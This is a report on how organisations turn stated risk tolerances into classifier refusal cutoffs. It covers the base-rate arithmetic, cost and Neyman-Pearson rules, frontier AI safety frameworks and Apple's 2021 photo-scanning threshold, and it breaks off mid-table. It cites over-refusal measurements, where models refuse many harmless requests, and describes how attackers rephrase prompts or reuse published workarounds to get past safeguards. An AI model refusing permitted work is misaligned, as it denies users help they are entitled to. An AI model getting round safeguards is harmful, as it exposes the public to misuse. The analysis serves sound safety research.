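# How a stated risk tolerance becomes a model's refusal threshold

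## From a stated tolerance to a cutoff: terms and arithmetic

A refusal threshold is the score at which an AI system declines a request or sends it to a stronger check. Companies that run chat systems use these thresholds to keep their products from helping with weapons, fraud or abuse. Their public statements about how much harm they will accept are usually in words, such as "low risk" or "no serious help to weapon makers". Someone has to turn those words into a number that software can use, and that number determines how many dangerous requests get an answer and how many harmless ones go unanswered.

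Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot "How to kill a python process". The prompt comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, and it is harmless because it only asks how to stop a running program written in the programming language Python. Two safeguards could still block an answer. One is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The developer can't adjust the strength of this tendency directly, and measures it by sending test prompts and counting refusals. The other safeguard is a classifier, an automated system that scores how likely a request or response is to be harmful. Many classifiers are language models too. For *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for AI moderators, Hu (2026) obtained scores from general-purpose models by asking a multiple-choice question (option A flags the text, option B lets it pass) and recording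 the probability that the model gave to each letter.

The system then compares the score with a cutoff, also called the refusal threshold. It acts if the score is at or above the cutoff, either by refusing the request or by using a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. It may also have an escalation trigger, a condition under which a flagged case goes to a stronger check, a human reviewer or the authorities, or leads to an account ban.

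Neither the message nor its score determines where the cutoff goes. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a risk score from 0 to 100 and suggests cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. If the Python question scored 45, a strict or moderate service would refuse it and a loose one would answer. The paper also suggests choosing the cutoff from data by labelling a small set of examples, trying the cutoffs between 0 and 100, and keeping the one with the highest F1, a common measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. This method is less objective than it looks, because F1 assigns relative weights to the two possible errors, and nobody in charge of the organisation's risk chose those weights.

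### Tolerance, appetite and capability thresholds

In this report, risk tolerance means the amount of a given harm that an organisation says, in words or numbers, it will accept. Official usage is looser. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists several definitions, some about an acceptable degree of risk and one about acceptable variance in performance. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, describes tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry norm sets a level, the organisation has to define a reasonable one itself.

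Risk appetite is the types and overall amount of risk that senior leaders will take on, and a risk tolerance applies that appetite to something specific. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) gives paired examples. Under an imaginary retailer's appetite statement, service disruptions on customer-facing websites "must be minimized", while its tolerance statement lets regional managers permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers. An imaginary university accepts the loss of up to 10% of its students' laptops, provided they hold no sensitive data, because its leaders have no appetite for losing such data. An engineer could build to either tolerance statement, but not to "minimized", because it sets no limit. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) ask for tolerance statements with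 "clear and measurable boundaries" where possible, along with indicators that warn when a boundary is near. Many public promises about AI lack such boundaries, so by that standard they are statements of appetite.

A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards before going further. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how a tolerance could determine one. They call a tolerance stated as a limit on likelihood and severity a "risk threshold". The organisation first sets this limit. It then builds a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to actual injury, and looks for the ability at which estimated risk would cross the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform this choice but not dictate it, because estimates of AI risk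 are so unreliable.

A capability threshold determines whether a model needs a classifier, and a cutoff determines how the classifier handles each request. Both should follow from the same risk tolerance. Deriving the cutoff takes more steps, because a harmful answer leads to injury only if the person who receives it acts on it and succeeds. A limit on harmful answers is therefore only as good a proxy for a limit on injuries as the risk model that connects them.

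### The two errors, counted over one day

A cutoff can lead to two kinds of error. Over-refusal, or a false positive, means refusing a request that the organisation's policy allows, as with the Python question. Under-refusal, also called a false negative or miss, means answering a request that should be refused under the policy. Both errors are defined relative to the policy, so a refusal can be correct in this sense and still be a bad idea if the policy is bad.

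Suppose a chat service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That fraction is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful before any filtering. It comes to 100 harmful requests a day. Suppose also that the classifier has a recall of 95%, recall being the share of harmful requests that it blocks, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The day then looks like this:

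| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

The classifier misses five harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that were harmful, is 95 out of roughly 10,095, or 0.94%. Although it correctly allows about 99.9% of harmless requests, more than 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. This happens because the base rate of harmful requests is so low that the roughly 0.1% of harmless requests blocked by mistake far outnumber the 95 harmful ones caught.

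Test sets hide this because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful prompts than real traffic does. On a test set split evenly between harmful and benign prompts, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), for instance, draws 500 benign queries from one collection and its harmful prompts from another, treats the refusal rate on the harmful prompts as recall, and counts refusals of benign ones against precision. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but it doesn't show what precision would be in deployment.

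Rarity also makes the misses hard to find. The model should have refused five of the day's nearly 10 million answered requests, so an auditor sampling those requests at random would have to read about 2 million to expect a single miss. Organisations therefore mostly estimate recall on prompts they already know to be harmful, and hope that real attackers write similar ones.

A cutoff's operating point is the pair of error rates it produces, here 5% of harmful requests missed and 0.1% of harmless ones blocked. A single accuracy figure does not show both rates. Hu ran moderators on seven safety test sets, each split about evenly between harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

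### The cost rule

One standard way to derive a cutoff starts from prices. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule its usual form. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of answering a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Answering is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper course when

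p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is one half. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cutoff is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. A request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless would then be blocked, because its 0.02% chance of being harmful is above the cutoff. Such a block can be sensible, as in Elkan's example of a bank that holds up a very large card payment that is probably legitimate. An organisation's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

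The costs need not be money, and only their ratio affects the decision. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which applies Elkan's rule to documents that an AI system retrieves and that an attacker may have planted, calls this ratio "a governance input": whoever is responsible for the deployment has to set it, and it can't be learned from data. The paper works with illustrative ratios from 1 to 20. It also assigns a cost to sending a case to review, because otherwise the best policy would be to escalate everything. If that cost is low, the policy can still send too many cases to review. Suppose a reviewer never errs and each review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful block. At a ratio of 10,000, review then has the lowest expected cost for every request with a probability of harm between 0.00001 and 0.9. The lower end of that range is the base rate in the example, so a person would have to review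 nearly every request that is more suspicious than average.

The cost rule requires a stated tolerance to specify how many people the service may wrongly turn away to stop one harmful answer. Few organisations publish this number. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, remark that assigning such costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that in most applications experts cannot easily supply them. They mention the workaround of setting the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common to rare cases. In the example, this would count one miss as equal to 99,999 wrongful blocks and put the cutoff at the base rate. But this method weights a harm only by its rarity, so a rare nuisance would get the same weight as an equally rare catastrophe.

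Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. For a chat service, a workable baseline is giving no answer. C_block is then the good that a helpful answer would have done, and C_miss is the damage from a harmful one.

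#### Why the score has to be a probability

The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning it can be read as a probability, so that about a fifth of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) defines this formally as predictions made with confidence p being right a fraction p of the time, for every p. Guard models, which are language models built specifically to classify harmful text, often don't meet this standard. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard can rank requests well around its cutoff and still assign them inaccurate probabilities. Two of the strongest guards in that paper's comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had the less reliable confidence estimates.

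All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Dividing each model's raw score (the logarithm of its odds) by a single fitted number, between 2.7 and 9.0 depending on the model, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This changed no verdicts, because Hu's models flag an item when flagging is more likely than not flagging, and the division never moves a probability across one half. With a cutoff far from one half, the same correction would move requests across the cutoff, so an organisation that corrects its scores but keeps its cutoff has changed its policy, perhaps without noticing.

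Base rates cause a subtler failure. Elkan proved how a probability should change when a classifier is applied to a population with a different share of positives, provided that nothing else differs between the two populations. The correction multiplies the odds by a single factor. Suppose a classifier trained on data that was half harmful gives a request a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the correction divides those odds by about 100,000, so the true probability is roughly 1 in 1,000. Conversely, a cutoff of 0.0001 on the true probability corresponds to about 0.91 on the uncorrected score, so two engineers could report the same rule as blocking at 0.01% and at 91%.

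To confirm that requests scored 0.0001 really are harmful once in 10,000 times, someone would have to label tens of thousands of requests with scores near that value. Hu's whole benchmark has about 1,400 items. So at the very low cutoffs that severe harms require, the probability in the formula is mostly an extrapolation.

### The Neyman-Pearson rule

The other standard method caps one error rate and then makes the other as small as the cap allows, without assigning weights to the two errors. It comes from the statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1928 and 1933. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the convention that developed from those tests, which holds the capped error rate to a preset level, usually 0.05. When the method is applied to classifiers, the cap expresses the user's risk tolerance. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and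 NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) notes that users in many fields already have a level in mind that reflects their tolerance for one kind of error.

To set the cutoff, a developer collects requests known to be harmful, scores them, and sorts them by score. If the cap on misses is 1% and there are 1,000 such requests, the cutoff goes just above the tenth-lowest score, so that ten are missed and the rest are caught. Only the order of the scores matters, so a classifier with inaccurate probabilities will do if it ranks requests well. Elkan similarly recommends finding the cutoff by trial for one family of classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme.

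A stated tolerance fits this rule well if it gives a number for one type of error, such as "at most one miss a day." With 100 harmful requests a day, that tolerance allows a miss rate of 1%, so recall has to rise from 95% to 99%. The required recall again depends on the base rate. If the number of harmful requests doubled, the same tolerance would require 99.5% recall.

"At most" could refer to the daily average or to the count on nearly every day. A recall of 99% gives one miss a day on average, but if misses are independent, about one day in four will bring two or more. To stay within the limit on 95% of days, recall would have to reach about 99.65%. Recall measured on test prompts is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues point out that a classifier tuned to hit the cap exactly on a sample has a real chance of exceeding it in the wider population. Statistical guarantees against this exist,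 but they require a stricter cutoff.

The rule's weakness is that it limits only one of the two errors. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that the uncapped error can become large, and proposes letting the classifier leave some cases undecided to keep both error rates under control. Someone then has to deal with the undecided cases. Which error is capped matters as much as the level of the cap. With the customary 5% cap on misses, the example service lets through five harmful requests a day. If the 5% cap applies to wrongful blocks instead, the service may turn away half a million harmless requests a day.

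### Moving the cutoff, or improving the classifier

The number of extra false positives that would come with cutting misses from five a day to one depends on how far apart the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests are. As an illustration, suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. A recall of 95% with a false positive rate of 0.1% then implies that the two averages are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. Moving the cutoff along those curves gives the following results.

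| Where the cutoff sits | Recall | Misses a day | False positive rate | Wrongful blocks a day | Price of a miss, in wrongful blocks, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 5 | 0.1% | 10,000 | about 3,300 |
| Cost rule at 10,000 to 1 | 97% | 3 | 0.22% | about 22,000 | 10,000 |
| Cap of one miss a day | 99% | 1 | 0.8% | about 80,000 | about 82,000 |

Lowering the cutoff catches four more harmful requests a day and blocks 70,000 more harmless ones. The exact figures deserve little weight because real scores will not follow bell curves, especially at the edges. But a lower cutoff can only reduce misses and increase wrongful blocks, because it blocks everything the higher one did and more.

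The last column shows how the two rules connect. Every cutoff on the curve minimises total harm for some weight on a miss relative to a wrongful block. An organisation that caps misses at one a day implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as about 82,000 wrongful blocks, even if it never discusses that trade-off. Calculating this weight from the cap is a useful check on a tolerance that someone wrote down without doing the arithmetic.

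A better classifier moves the curves further apart, so both error rates can fall. If the averages were 5.4 standard deviations apart, the service could have 99% recall and keep its false positive rate at 0.1%. Or it could improve both, with recall near 98% and half as many wrongful blocks as before.

Comparisons between real models suggest that a better classifier can reduce over-refusal without letting more harm through. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Over-refusal ran from 0.26% to 40.70%, while several models kept harmful compliance near zero. If all 21 had been equally good at telling the two kinds of prompt apart and had differed only in strictness, the models that refused least should have complied with harm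 most, but they did not. In Hu's smaller comparison, moderators with fewer false alarms did tend to miss more. However, Qwen2.5-32B did better than Mistral-7B on both counts, with 19% against 40% false alarms and 9% against 10% misses, although Hu treats the Qwen result as indicative only. A high rate of over-refusal may therefore be necessary for safety with an organisation's present classifier but not with a better one it could buy or build.

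Which classifier is better can depend on the base rate. Hu combined the two error rates into one expected loss, weighting them by how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the two errors weighted equally, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest expected loss. Once harmful content fell to 5% or less, the lowest was OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harm but raises few false alarms. In the example, where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss counts as much as 10,000 wrongful blocks, OLMo's false alarms alone would produce about as much expected loss as answering every request with no filter. Hu's benign items include many chosen to look alarming, so false alarms should be rarer on everyday traffic. Still, a false positive rate that looks respectable on a benchmark can be far too high at a realistic base rate.

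### What the rate counts

Older safety fields are careful about units. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation guidance limits certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour, and that the UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. The first figure would be meaningless without "per flight-hour". Rates for chat systems often lack such a unit, and counting sessions instead of exchanges can change a figure fiftyfold.

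An exchange is one request and its reply. If a system wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and exchanges are independent, a harmless session of 50 exchanges has a 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, chance of containing no wrongful blocks. The other 4.9% of sessions contain at least one. In general, if the rate per exchange is r, the chance of at least one wrongful block in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A company that promised to wrongly block an exchange in no more than 0.1% of 50-exchange sessions would need a rate per exchange of about 0.002%.

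Wrongful blocks cluster rather than occurring independently, because the words that set off a classifier tend to recur in the same person's work. If they all fell in the same few sessions, the share of sessions affected could be as low as 0.1%, but nearly every exchange in those sessions would be blocked. A microbiologist may find the service useless while the average user never sees a refusal, and neither the rate per exchange nor the rate per session will show this difference.

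A classifier with 95% recall stops 19 harmful attempts in 20, but repeated attempts make a miss more likely. Someone who needs only one answer and rephrases the question 50 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, has about a 92% chance of getting it. In practice, a classifier that catches one wording will often catch the next, which lowers this probability, while attackers learn from each refusal, which raises it. The tolerance must therefore be defined as a limit on either harmful answers or people who obtain one. The cutoff alone cannot enforce a limit on people, which also depends heavily on the escalation trigger that ends the attempts.

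An organisation can therefore keep to its stated tolerance in one unit and break it in another, or change its cutoff and describe the result in whichever unit flatters it. Five questions help to pin a case down, whether it concerns a video platform, a weapons classifier or an asset manager:

1. What did the organisation state that it would accept, and in what unit?
2. What did it set: a cutoff, a cap on an error rate, a safety margin, an escalation trigger?
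3. Who set it?
4. What errors followed, in both directions?
5. Could an outsider check the setting against the statement?

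## What AI companies say they will tolerate, and a safety case that puts numbers on it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for the most severe harms their models could cause, such as a biological attack by someone who could not have managed it without the model's help. All three use capability thresholds. When a model reaches one and the company has added safeguards, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the companies gives a probability for that risk.

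### Acceptable risk in the companies' own words

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its standard for misuse calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. The standard applies once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" and uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, without adopting a legal definition.

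Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard at this threshold but can't guarantee that it will against attackers who keep adapting. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It argues that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

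Anthropic's plan lists safeguards, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the system it has used against weapons requests since 2025. The list also includes exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. The comparison with the earlier classifiers is the closest any of the three companies comes to a measurable requirement for misuse safeguards. But that requirement is based on what Anthropic had already built, and it would not change if ten times as many people tried to misuse the model.

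OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before the company deploys a model that reaches its High threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the likelihood of such harm. A company could limit the yearly chance to one in a hundred or one in a million and call either "sufficiently minimized".

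The procedure does have room for numbers. OpenAI lists the plausible routes to harm, matches safeguards to each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what "efficacy threshold" it should meet. The main text gives no value for that threshold, and OpenAI describes the examples in its appendix as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the passages on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

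Events in 2026 tested that wording. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, one level above High. The 2025 framework requires development at that level to halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model was at Critical. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview*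 (2026) cited much stronger protections. The decision may have been right, but nobody outside the company could have checked it against the stated tolerance, because "sufficiently minimize" sets no limit on the risk that may remain.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a much lower bar for severity. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian and European rules, and it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". These margins allow OpenAI to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it can't rule that out. They don't refer to harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose.

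Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), safeguards are adequate once the increase in likelihood of harm from a release "has been reduced to an acceptable level". A model reaches the main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size, but Google DeepMind gives no value for it and doesn't define "severe" in numbers. A model that reaches the threshold needs tested safeguards and a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to assessment, that the risk is acceptable. The company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

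| | Acceptable misuse risk | Who decides | Numbers attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No significant rise in the chance of catastrophic harm | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None for misuse |
| OpenAI | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Size of the harm only |
| Google DeepMind | Risk at "an acceptable level" | The "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name | None |

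All of these decision-makers work inside the companies, and all three companies allow competitors' conduct to affect their decisions. Google DeepMind lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors in its assessment. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, a decision that depends heavily on the risk other developers already pose also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A competitor's release can therefore change the safeguards a company requires, even if the company's own model and users stay the same.

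### The case for stating a number, and the main objection

Other industries do state numerical risk limits, such as one in a billion per flight-hour in aviation and 1 in 10,000 per plant-year for British nuclear plants. Engineers in those fields can estimate risk from long records of how engines, pumps and valves fail. AI companies have no comparable record of people trying to build weapons with a chatbot.

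Koessler and colleagues, who cite both figures, argue that AI companies should state such limits anyway. One of their sample thresholds is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such a limit more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. Stated limits would also allow comparisons between fields. If a company accepted the same yearly risk from biology and from cyberattacks, an outsider could ask why its safeguards were so much stricter for one than the other.

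Koessler and colleagues largely accept that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to act on them, so they want risk thresholds only to inform capability thresholds. A company would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk thresholds could play a more direct role if the estimates become more reliable. They also argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

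This answers only part of the objection. If a company uses a bad estimate to set a capability threshold, the error carries over to the threshold, and later decisions look firmer than they are. But a company that sets the threshold without an estimate is still assuming something about how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed. Writing the assumption down lets others dispute it, and commits the company to an answer before a finished model and a launch date put pressure on it to choose a convenient one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published capability thresholds and rely on them, but none has published the risk limit that should come first.

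### From a yearly limit to a limit per attempt

An invented example shows what such a limit would require of a company's safeguards. Suppose the company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone causes a catastrophe with its model's help. It expects 5 serious attempts a year, counting one person's or group's whole effort as a single attempt, even if it involves hundreds of requests. It estimates that an attempt has a 2% chance of success once the model has helped, since most people would still fail at the practical work.

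If the safeguards stopped nobody, the expected number of catastrophes would be 5 × 0.02, or 0.1 a year, which is one a decade. The limit is a thousand times lower. If T is the yearly limit, N the number of attempts and s the chance of success once helped, then the largest share of attempts that may get past the safeguards is

q = T / (N × s) = 0.0001 / (5 × 0.02) = 0.001.

At most 1 attempt in 1,000 may get through.

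The formula only multiplies and divides, so a tenfold error in any input moves the answer tenfold. Errors in two inputs can compound:

| Yearly limit | Attempts a year | Chance of success once helped | Share of attempts that may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
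| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 1 in 10 |

The last two rows use the same tolerance, but in one the safeguards have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000, and in the other they only have to stop nine in ten. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how many people make serious attempts, and by another factor of ten about how many would succeed, so an outsider could learn very little from a published tolerance about the safeguards it requires unless the inputs were published too.

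The calculation is still useful under this kind of uncertainty, but the limit tends to be tighter. Suppose the company thinks that 0.5, 5 and 50 attempts a year are equally likely. Expected harm depends on the average, which is 18.5. Using the average instead of the middle value, 5, lowers the permitted share from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,700, so a company that uses the middle value will accept more risk than it said it would.

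The example also attributes to the model every catastrophe that follows its help, though some of those attempts would have succeeded anyway. If an attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without the model, the model adds only 1.5 percentage points, and the permitted share rises to about 1 in 750. If a competitor's unguarded model already gave the same help, this one would add almost nothing, and the formula would let the company drop its safeguards altogether. Several companies could each correctly reason this way and together leave the help freely available. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor guards against the worst of this.

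Suppose the company accepts the limit of 1 in 1,000 and wants to show that it meets it. If the safeguards withstood about 3,000 independent test attempts without failing, the company could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below that limit. Each test would have to imitate a determined person's entire effort, perhaps over months. Waiting for 3,000 real attempts instead would take 600 years at five a year.

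### A safety case built on effort

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues (2025) start from the effort needed to defeat the safeguards, which a developer can measure more easily. They walk through a hypothetical developer's full argument that its AI assistant poses little risk of misuse.

The developer first hires a red team to get answers to a set of prohibited requests. The testers face the same safeguards that a real misuser would, such as refusals and account bans. The developer records how much effort they need, for example how many days of work it takes to get a given number of requests answered.

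The effort needed to get past the safeguards goes into what the paper calls an uplift model, which calculates how much harm the assistant adds to what people would do without it. The other inputs are the number of people who try to cause harm in a year, the effort they are willing to spend, the chance that a given effort succeeds with and without the assistant, and the damage from a success. The model treats safeguards as extra work, which makes some people give up and leaves others less time for the rest of their project. The developer can then estimate the expected harm per year without the assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. The risk that the release adds is the difference between the estimates with the guarded assistant and with no assistant, and the developer compares this with its limit.

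The invented example shows how demanding this can be. Suppose the safeguards add six months of work for an attacker, and only one attempt in ten would continue for that long. Five attempts a year then become half an attempt, and with a 2% chance of success the expected rate is 0.01 a year. That is a tenth of the rate without safeguards, but still a hundred times the limit. If safeguards reduced risk only by making attackers give up, meeting the limit would require enough added work to end 999 in 1,000 attempts. The estimate would then depend on the most patient attacker in a thousand, the kind the developer knows least about.

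If someone publishes a working way around the safeguards after release, the time needed to defeat them may fall from six months to an afternoon, and expected harm rises towards the unguarded level even though the classifier and its cutoff have not changed. In the safety case, the developer therefore keeps watching for new attacks, recalculates the risk, and has to respond before too much harm accumulates. A short breach may be tolerable under a yearly limit, but with the invented figures, an unguarded assistant uses up the year's allowance of 0.0001 in about nine hours, so this company would have to respond very quickly.

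Clymer and colleagues offer their method as one possible path. Its most measurable input is the red team's effort, which only approximates the effort of real misusers, since paid testers may be more skilled than most misusers and less persistent than the worst. The number of attempts and the chance of success depend on expert judgement, which brings back the tenfold errors in the table above. The risk model also covers only the routes to harm that its builders included. A thief who copied the AI model and ran it elsewhere would not have to defeat the classifier, which is one reason the companies' frameworks treat security separately.

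Even so, the safety case improves on "sufficiently minimize" because a critic can point to the input that looks wrong and recalculate. A developer can also use it to compare remedies. If responding faster to published attacks cuts expected harm more than a stricter cutoff does, the developer can choose the faster response and refuse fewer harmless requests.

### Why a limit per attempt is not a recall per request

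The classifier recall needed to meet the limit of "1 attempt in 1,000" depends on how many answers the attacker needs and how many tries the service allows. It would be 99.9% only if each attempt consisted of a single request.

The table below shows this calculation, assuming that misses are independent. The last column uses the classifier from the earlier example, whose scores follow bell curves. In that example, it caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless ones.

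| What the attempt involves | Recall needed per request | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, one try | 99.9% | 5% |
| One answer, three tries before a lasting ban | about 99.97% | 9% |
| One answer, 50 tries | about 99.998% | 26% |
| Twenty different answers, one try at each | about 29% | fewer than 1 in 10 million |

The same limit per attempt can require a classifier that blocks a quarter of all harmless requests or one that almost no ordinary user would notice. This range is so wide that the exact shape of the curves matters little. The third row also shows why a company might prefer to limit the number of tries. A ban after three tries gives the same protection with about a third as many wrongful blocks, provided that the banned person can't open another account.

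Independence is a poor assumption in the last row, because an attacker who finds a wording the classifier misses may be able to reuse it for all twenty answers. If so, getting the twentieth answer is hardly more difficult than getting the first, and the attempt's chance of success is roughly the chance of finding such a wording. The red team's effort measures that chance better than recall on a fixed set of test prompts does. A stricter cutoff helps only if it also catches requests that use that wording.

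## Apple's photo-scanning plan of 2021, a cutoff calculated from a stated error rate

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Before launch, Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), written for the general public, put the chance of flagging an innocent account at "less than one in one trillion account per year". The AI companies have not given a comparable number for their most severe risks. On August 13, about a week after the announcement, Apple published the cutoff it had calculated from that rate, 30 matching photos, along with most of the inputs.

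### How the system would have counted matches

Apple's NeuralHash algorithm would have reduced each photo to a short fingerprint, and the phone would have compared this with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The software would not have judged what a photo showed. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) explains that such a function gives similar images similar values, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely after a tiny edit. A cropped or black-and-white copy should therefore keep the original's fingerprint. Child safety organisations would have supplied the list, and Apple planned to use only fingerprints that at least two of them, under different governments, had submitted independently.

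The phone would have attached an encrypted record to each uploaded photo without learning whether the photo matched. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes how each matching photo would give Apple's servers one piece of a decryption key. The cutoff was a count of matches rather than a score, and the servers could rebuild the key and read the matching records only after an account exceeded it. Phones would also send some fake matches so that Apple could not tell how close an account was to the cutoff.

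Once an account passed the cutoff, Apple could open low-resolution copies of the matching photos but none of its other photos. If a second check and a human reviewer confirmed that the matching photos showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. The user could appeal.

### From one in a trillion to 30 matches

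In the *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) described a test of NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images. Three of them falsely matched NCMEC's list. For its calculation, Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million. It called this margin "two orders of magnitude", though the factor is about 33. With only three false matches, the true rate for photos like those tested could be higher than the test found, but it is unlikely to be above 9 in 100 million. Apple added a second margin by assuming that every iCloud library was larger than the largest one it held.

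Apple did not print its formula. The standard one, which Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples* had already applied to the plan, is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. If a library holds n innocent photos, and each has an independent chance p of a false match, the chance of 30 or more false matches is

P = Σ (from k = 30 to n) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos out of n. The table gives the result for p = 1 in a million, along with the lowest cutoff that would keep the promise for a library of each size.

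| Photos in the library | False matches expected | Chance of 30 or more | Lowest cutoff that keeps the chance below one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ | 8 |
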